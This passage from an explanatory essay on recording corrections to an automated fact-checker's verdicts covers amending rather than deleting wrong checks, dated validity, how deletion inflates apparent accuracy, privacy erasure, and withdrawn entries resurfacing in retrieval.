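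Software can log every page and entry that a checker opens, but it can't easily tell which of them affected the result. When a check is withdrawn, the developer can have the software reopen every check whose log includes it, which causes some unnecessary work, or only the checks that cite it in their stated grounds, which may leave out some that relied on it without citing it. Reopening more is safer when missing an affected check would do serious harm. An unaffected check should take little effort to close if its grounds clearly rest on other evidence.

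The W3C vocabulary can also record where a provenance record itself came from. An amendment needs this because a reader may want to know who made it and on what evidence. W3C's accompanying notation, *PROV-N*, has separate relations for invalidation and revision, much as the ledger has separate steps for withdrawing and replacing a verdict.

Older entries can also become useful again when a newer one fails. The system that Zhang and colleagues describe records mathematical bounds, such as the number of queries that suffice to solve a problem. Suppose it has one proof that 100 queries are enough and a later proof that 80 are enough, so its current bound is 80. If a reviewer finds a gap in the later proof, the system changes that proof's status and recalculates the bound from the remaining evidence. It can return to 100 because the later entry didn't overwrite the earlier one.

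The same system ties each review to the version of the argument the reviewer examined and to the results that version depended on. Likewise, a pass should apply only to the wording the checker saw. If an editor changes "more than 10,000" to "more than 12,000", the claim becomes false, and the earlier pass must not carry over to the new sentence.

One fault can affect many checks. If a bug makes the checker read the 2025 row whenever someone asks about 2026, the developer may have to amend hundreds of entries. Journals face a similar problem when they discover organised fraud. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, each notice in a batch retraction should make clear that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation. COPE also recommends offering a new review of articles by authors who weren't involved.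 The developer can likewise give every affected entry the same fault code, then rerun each check, because some verdicts will turn out to be correct, as the one on 10,000 arrivals did.

### Wrong checks and outdated ones

A check can be correct when it is made and out of date later. On 10 June 2026, a checker that consulted the government's website would have been right to pass "Keir Starmer is prime minister". Andy Burnham took office in July, so the claim is now false, but the check was not a mistake. If a checker passed the same claim on 15 September because it relied on a June copy of the website, that check was wrong from the start.

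Only the September check needs an amendment. For the June check, the developer adds an entry with the date on which the claim stopped being true. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* makes the same distinction. Editors deprecate only statements that were never correct, so if a school's enrollment differed between 2012 and 2021, both figures stay in the database as valid statements with their dates.

Wikidata's help pages use Honoré de Balzac's date of death as an example. Most sources give 18 August 1850, but a catalogue of the German National Library gives 19 August. Wikidata keeps the later date, with its source, and marks it as incorrect. Someone who finds 19 August in the catalogue can then see that editors have already rejected it. If they had deleted the date, the next reader of the catalogue might well have added it again.

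Confusing the two kinds of check distorts the error rates. Suppose that 20 of the 855 true claims the checker passed in the example later became false. An auditor who labelled them by today's facts would count them as misses, making 60 misses instead of 40. The detection rate would appear to fall from 60% to 50%, although the checker had done nothing differently. Reference labels therefore have to be based on the facts as they were on the date of the check.

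*Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* recommends storing two dates for each change: when it took effect and when the system recorded it. Suppose the developer's database did not include Burnham's July appointment until 20 September. A reviewer examining the check of 15 September needs the July date to see that the verdict was wrong, and the 20 September date to see that the checker could not have found the appointment in that database.

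The record doesn't update itself when the facts change, so a separate process has to recheck the sources from time to time and add an entry for each check, even if it found no change. Claims about who holds an office need rechecking more often than claims about the total for a completed half-year, which become wrong only if the statisticians revise it. Between checks, the record shows only what the source contained on the date of the last check.

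### What deletion does to the error rates

In the audit described earlier, 54 of the 305 verdicts were wrong. These were 45 false alarms among the 105 flags and 9 misses among the 200 sampled passes. The table shows how the audited record would look under three ways of correcting them.

| What the developer does with the 54 wrong checks | Checks on record | Visible errors | Flag precision | Pass reliability |
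|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amends them and keeps the originals | 305 | 54 | 57% | 95.5% |
| Deletes them | 251 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Overwrites the verdicts | 305 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Deleting the wrong checks leaves 60 correct flags and 191 correct passes, so the checker appears perfect, as any checker would, however bad it was. Overwriting the wrong results with correct ones is harder to detect because all 305 checks remain, with no gap in the numbering. The record would then contain 69 flags and 236 passes, all correct.

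The developer needs the real error rates to interpret the next batch of claims. In the earlier example, she used them to estimate an accuracy of 80% from a pass rate of 84%. If she took d to be 100% and f to be zero, as the cleaned-up record suggests, she would estimate 84%. She would also see no reason to have anyone review the flags, even though nearly half of them are on true claims.

Deleting only some of the errors distorts the rates in another way. Users are more likely to complain about false alarms, which block statements they know to be true, than about misses, which they may never notice. If the developer removes the 45 false alarms and leaves the misses, f falls to zero while d stays at 60%. For a pass rate of 89.5%, the correction formula would then give an accuracy of 82.5% instead of 90%.

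Keeping the original verdicts makes it possible to calculate two sets of rates. Suppose the developer correctly amends all 54 wrong verdicts. The table compares the record of all 1,000 claims before and after these amendments.

| | As first recorded | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 45 | 0 |
| Misses | 40 | 31 |
| Checker error | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 5% | 0% |
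| Flag precision | 57% | 100% |
| Pass reliability | 95.5% | 96.7% |

The 31 remaining misses are among the 695 passes that nobody audited. The developer can't identify them, but she can estimate from the audit sample that there are about that many.

The developer should use the rates as first recorded to predict how the checker will do on new claims, because no reviewer has yet corrected its verdicts on those claims. The amended rates include reviewers' corrections, so they describe the record that readers now rely on. If the developer put the amended values of d and f into the correction formula for new claims, a pass rate of 89.5% would give an estimated accuracy of 85%, which is 5 points too low.

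The number of amendments is also a poor measure of the checker's error rate. Dividing the 54 amendments by all 1,000 checks gives 5.4%, which is below the true rate of 8.5% because most of the passes went unexamined. Dividing by the 305 audited checks gives 17.7%, which is far too high because the audit included every flag but fewer than a quarter of the passes. A developer who publishes the number of amendments should also publish how many checks people re-examined and how they chose them. Otherwise, a team that audits more thoroughly will appear to have a worse checker.

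Checks with a correct verdict but bad evidence need a separate count. In the ledger above, a reviewer withdrew the first check, but the developer still counts it as a correct pass when she calculates d and f. She counts the check of the monthly average as a miss. Treating every withdrawn check as a wrong verdict would overstate how often the checker misjudges claims. The separate count lets her measure how often it reads the wrong table.

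Reference labels can be wrong too, and the developer should amend them in the same way, which works only if she has kept the individual verdicts. Kim and colleagues released the verdict on each reference for every language model that worked from memory in their main comparison, so anyone can recalculate those models' rates after a label changes. They released only summary figures for the checker that just looked up DOIs, so recalculating its rates would mean running it again.

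### Problems with keeping every check

Privacy law may require a developer to erase part of the record. If a claim concerns a private person, her name or medical history may appear in the claim, the saved evidence and the tool log. Marking the check as withdrawn would leave all of this readable. Wikidata's help pages include a similar exception, under which editors may not use deprecation to keep personal information that has no public source.

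Publishers have a procedure for such cases that developers could adapt. *Amending the Scientific Record*, from the publisher MDPI, explains that a retracted paper normally stays on the journal's website with a "RETRACTED" watermark. In exceptional circumstances, the publisher removes the paper and leaves only its title, the authors' names and a notice giving the reason. In a check record, however, the names may be what the developer has to erase. As far as the law allows, she could keep the entry number, the dates, the verdict, the reference label and a note that she erased the rest. An erased false alarm would then still count as one of the 45, although nobody could examine it again. Replacing a name with a hash may not protect the person, because someone who suspects whose name it is can hash that name and compare the results.

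Records also grow as checks accumulate, but text takes little space. If each check saves 100 kilobytes of text, a million checks need 100 gigabytes. Images and video take much more. Saving each page once and linking every check that uses it to that copy would reduce the total. The developer doesn't have to log everything. The FDA Group's *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems* quotes the FDA's view that an audit trail should cover the actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". For a check, that would include the searches, the pages opened and any change of verdict, but not every cursor movement.

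A long history is more of a problem for readers than for computers. Most readers want to know the current verdict, so software can work it out from the entries and display it first, with the history underneath. If the developer kept only this summary, she couldn't reconstruct the full record from it.

A more serious danger is that a model will retrieve a withdrawn check and rely on it. If the model searches the ledger, a question about small boats may bring up entry 1, with its total of 20,000 and its pass, but not the amendment in entry 3. The model would then repeat the mistake with what looks like official support.

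Wikidata deals with this by leaving deprecated statements out of search results unless someone asks for them. A user once complained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Visually distinguish deprecated statements in Wikidata UI* that Wikidata's web pages displayed deprecated statements in the same way as correct ones, so casual readers could easily confuse the two. The help page on ranks now describes an icon for each rank, but a model that reads only the text of a page might not see the icons.

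JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* advises journals to keep retracted articles online and mark them clearly as retracted wherever they appear. A check ledger can do this without altering the stored entry if software puts "withdrawn on 12 August, see entries 3 and 5" in front of the text whenever it retrieves entry 1. *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* also recommends that a search for the thing decided should automatically bring up the history of the decision, because people seldom look for a warning they don't know exists. By default, though, a model that needs only the number of arrivals should get entry 5 alone. The developer can test the arrangement by asking the model questions whose answers appear in withdrawn checks and counting how often it repeats those answers.

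Copies outside the ledger are harder to control. The model may have saved the figure of 20,000 in its notes or in a summary of an earlier conversation, where a label added to the ledger won't appear. With a record of which outputs used each check, the developer at least knows where to look for copies.

Amendments can also be wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example overturned 36 of the 45 false alarms but also 6 of the 60 correct flags, so 6 of the 42 amendments were mistaken. If the developer had deleted the original flags, nobody could restore those six, and six false claims would remain in the record as true. With the originals in place, a later reviewer can add a second amendment to reinstate a flag and reopen anything that relied on the flag's withdrawal.

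This could lead to two reviewers overturning each other indefinitely. To prevent it, the developer can require every amendment to identify a specific fault or bring new evidence. If both sides have evidence and nobody can settle the matter, the verdict should be "no verdict", with both sets of evidence attached. Wikidata's editors can similarly attach a note that a statement is disputed, and name whoever disputes it, without changing the statement's rank.
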